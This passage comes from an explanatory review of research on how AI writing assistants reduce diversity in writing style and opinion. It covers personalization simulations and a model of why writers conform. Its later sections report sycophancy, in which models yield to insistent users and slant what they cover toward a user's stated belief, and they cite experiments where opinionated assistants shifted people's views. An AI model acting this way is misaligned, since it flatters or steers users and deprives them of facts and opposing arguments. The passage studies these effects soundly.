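where p_i is now the author's updated style, p̄ is the average of all authors' updated styles, and β is how much of its old style the model keeps. The degree of personalization is ρ. At ρ = 0 every model learns only from the average, which is the same as the second arrangement, and at ρ = 1 each model learns only from its own author.

Thejaswi and colleagues simulated 100 authors for 200 rounds and measured diversity by the average Jensen–Shannon divergence between their styles. The average started near 0.175 and fell to about 0.057 with the shared model that learned from everyone. With personalized models, it ended at about 0.095 for ρ = 2/3 and 0.171 for ρ = 1.

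Personalization preserves more of the differences between authors' preferred styles. Suppose every author has λ = 0.5. With a shared model, each author settles halfway between their preferred style and the model's, so half of every difference remains. A personalized model also moves toward its author, which raises the remaining share to (1 − λ)/(1 − ρλ), or 75 percent at ρ = 2/3 and 100 percent at ρ = 1. With full personalization (ρ = 1), the author and the model both move toward the author's preferred style until they match it.

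This result depends on the assumption that using the model never changes what an author prefers. If authors had no fixed preference and moved toward their models (λ = 1), even full personalization would leave a permanent loss of variety. With α = β = 0.25, for example, each author would end up 31 percent of the way from their original style to the common style the models started with.

The simulation draws authors' starting styles and preferred styles independently from the same distribution. At ρ = 1, authors therefore end up about as varied as they began, but with different styles, so the figure of 0.171 also doesn't mean that they kept their original voices.

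Real preferences may well shift. Nguyen and colleagues cite a study by Zhou and colleagues in which people's work remained more alike after they lost access to AI. Thejaswi and colleagues chose the simulation's parameters for illustration rather than estimating them from data, so the numbers are not forecasts. The model also covers style but not opinions, and leaves out other influences on writing, such as friends and editors.

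### Why writers may conform too much

Thejaswi and colleagues also treat conformity as a choice, which gives a more exact version of the externality. In this part, everyone uses the same unchanging model. Let b be the value of writing in the familiar style that readers find easy, c the cost of departing from one's own style, and θ the value of standing out from other authors. If these are the same for everyone and b is greater than 2θ, each author chooses

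λ = (b − θ)/(b − θ + c),

but the authors as a group would be best off with

λ = (b − 2θ)/(b − 2θ + c).

With b = 3 and c = θ = 1, authors choose 0.67 when 0.5 would be better for the group. At 0.5, diversity, measured by squared distances between styles, would be 2.25 times as high. Authors choose too high a value because an author who stays distinctive also makes everyone else more distinctive by comparison, and gets no reward for that.

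If nobody values standing out (θ = 0), the two formulas agree and a common style is simply convenient. The formulas assume that authors differ from the model's style in unrelated ways. If two authors share quirks and one moves toward the model's style, the other can become more distinctive.

### The risk of agreeing with everyone

With full personalization, each model in the simulation ends up with exactly its author's style, so the population stays varied but no assistant offers its author anything unfamiliar. That may be harmless for sentence structure, but an assistant that did the same with opinions and evidence would put its user in an echo chamber.

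Models do adjust their content in this way, which researchers call *sycophancy*. In the tests described earlier, models gave in to insistent users or covered less of a debate after a user revealed a belief. But those tests measured only what models write, so they don't show that users' own views became narrower.

The evidence about users comes from assistants that promote a particular view. Padmakumar and He cite experiments by Jakesch and colleagues and by Bhat and colleagues, in which models that argued for one side of an issue shifted the opinions people expressed in their writing. *Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests how this can happen. People writing with an opinionated assistant went from coming up with their own ideas to judging and expanding on the assistant's.

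An assistant that always takes the user's side could plausibly harden existing views in the same way, but these experiments did not test this. Sourati and colleagues also compare the influence of language models to an echo chamber, but they are concerned about a different danger, that everyone will hear the same few dominant views. Here they argue by analogy rather than from measurements.

Both dangers could occur at once. Suppose an assistant agrees with each resident's view on car-free streets but gives all the supporters of each plan the same few arguments. The three camps would remain as far apart, while people within each camp would come to sound alike. Padmakumar and He's results make this plausible, since the increased similarity between essays came from the key points that InstructGPT contributed.

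A developer can reduce both risks by personalizing tone and sentence style more than facts and opposing arguments. Matching each user's style helps preserve variety between people and withholds no information from them. But a user who never sees a fact or an opposing argument can't decide whether it matters.
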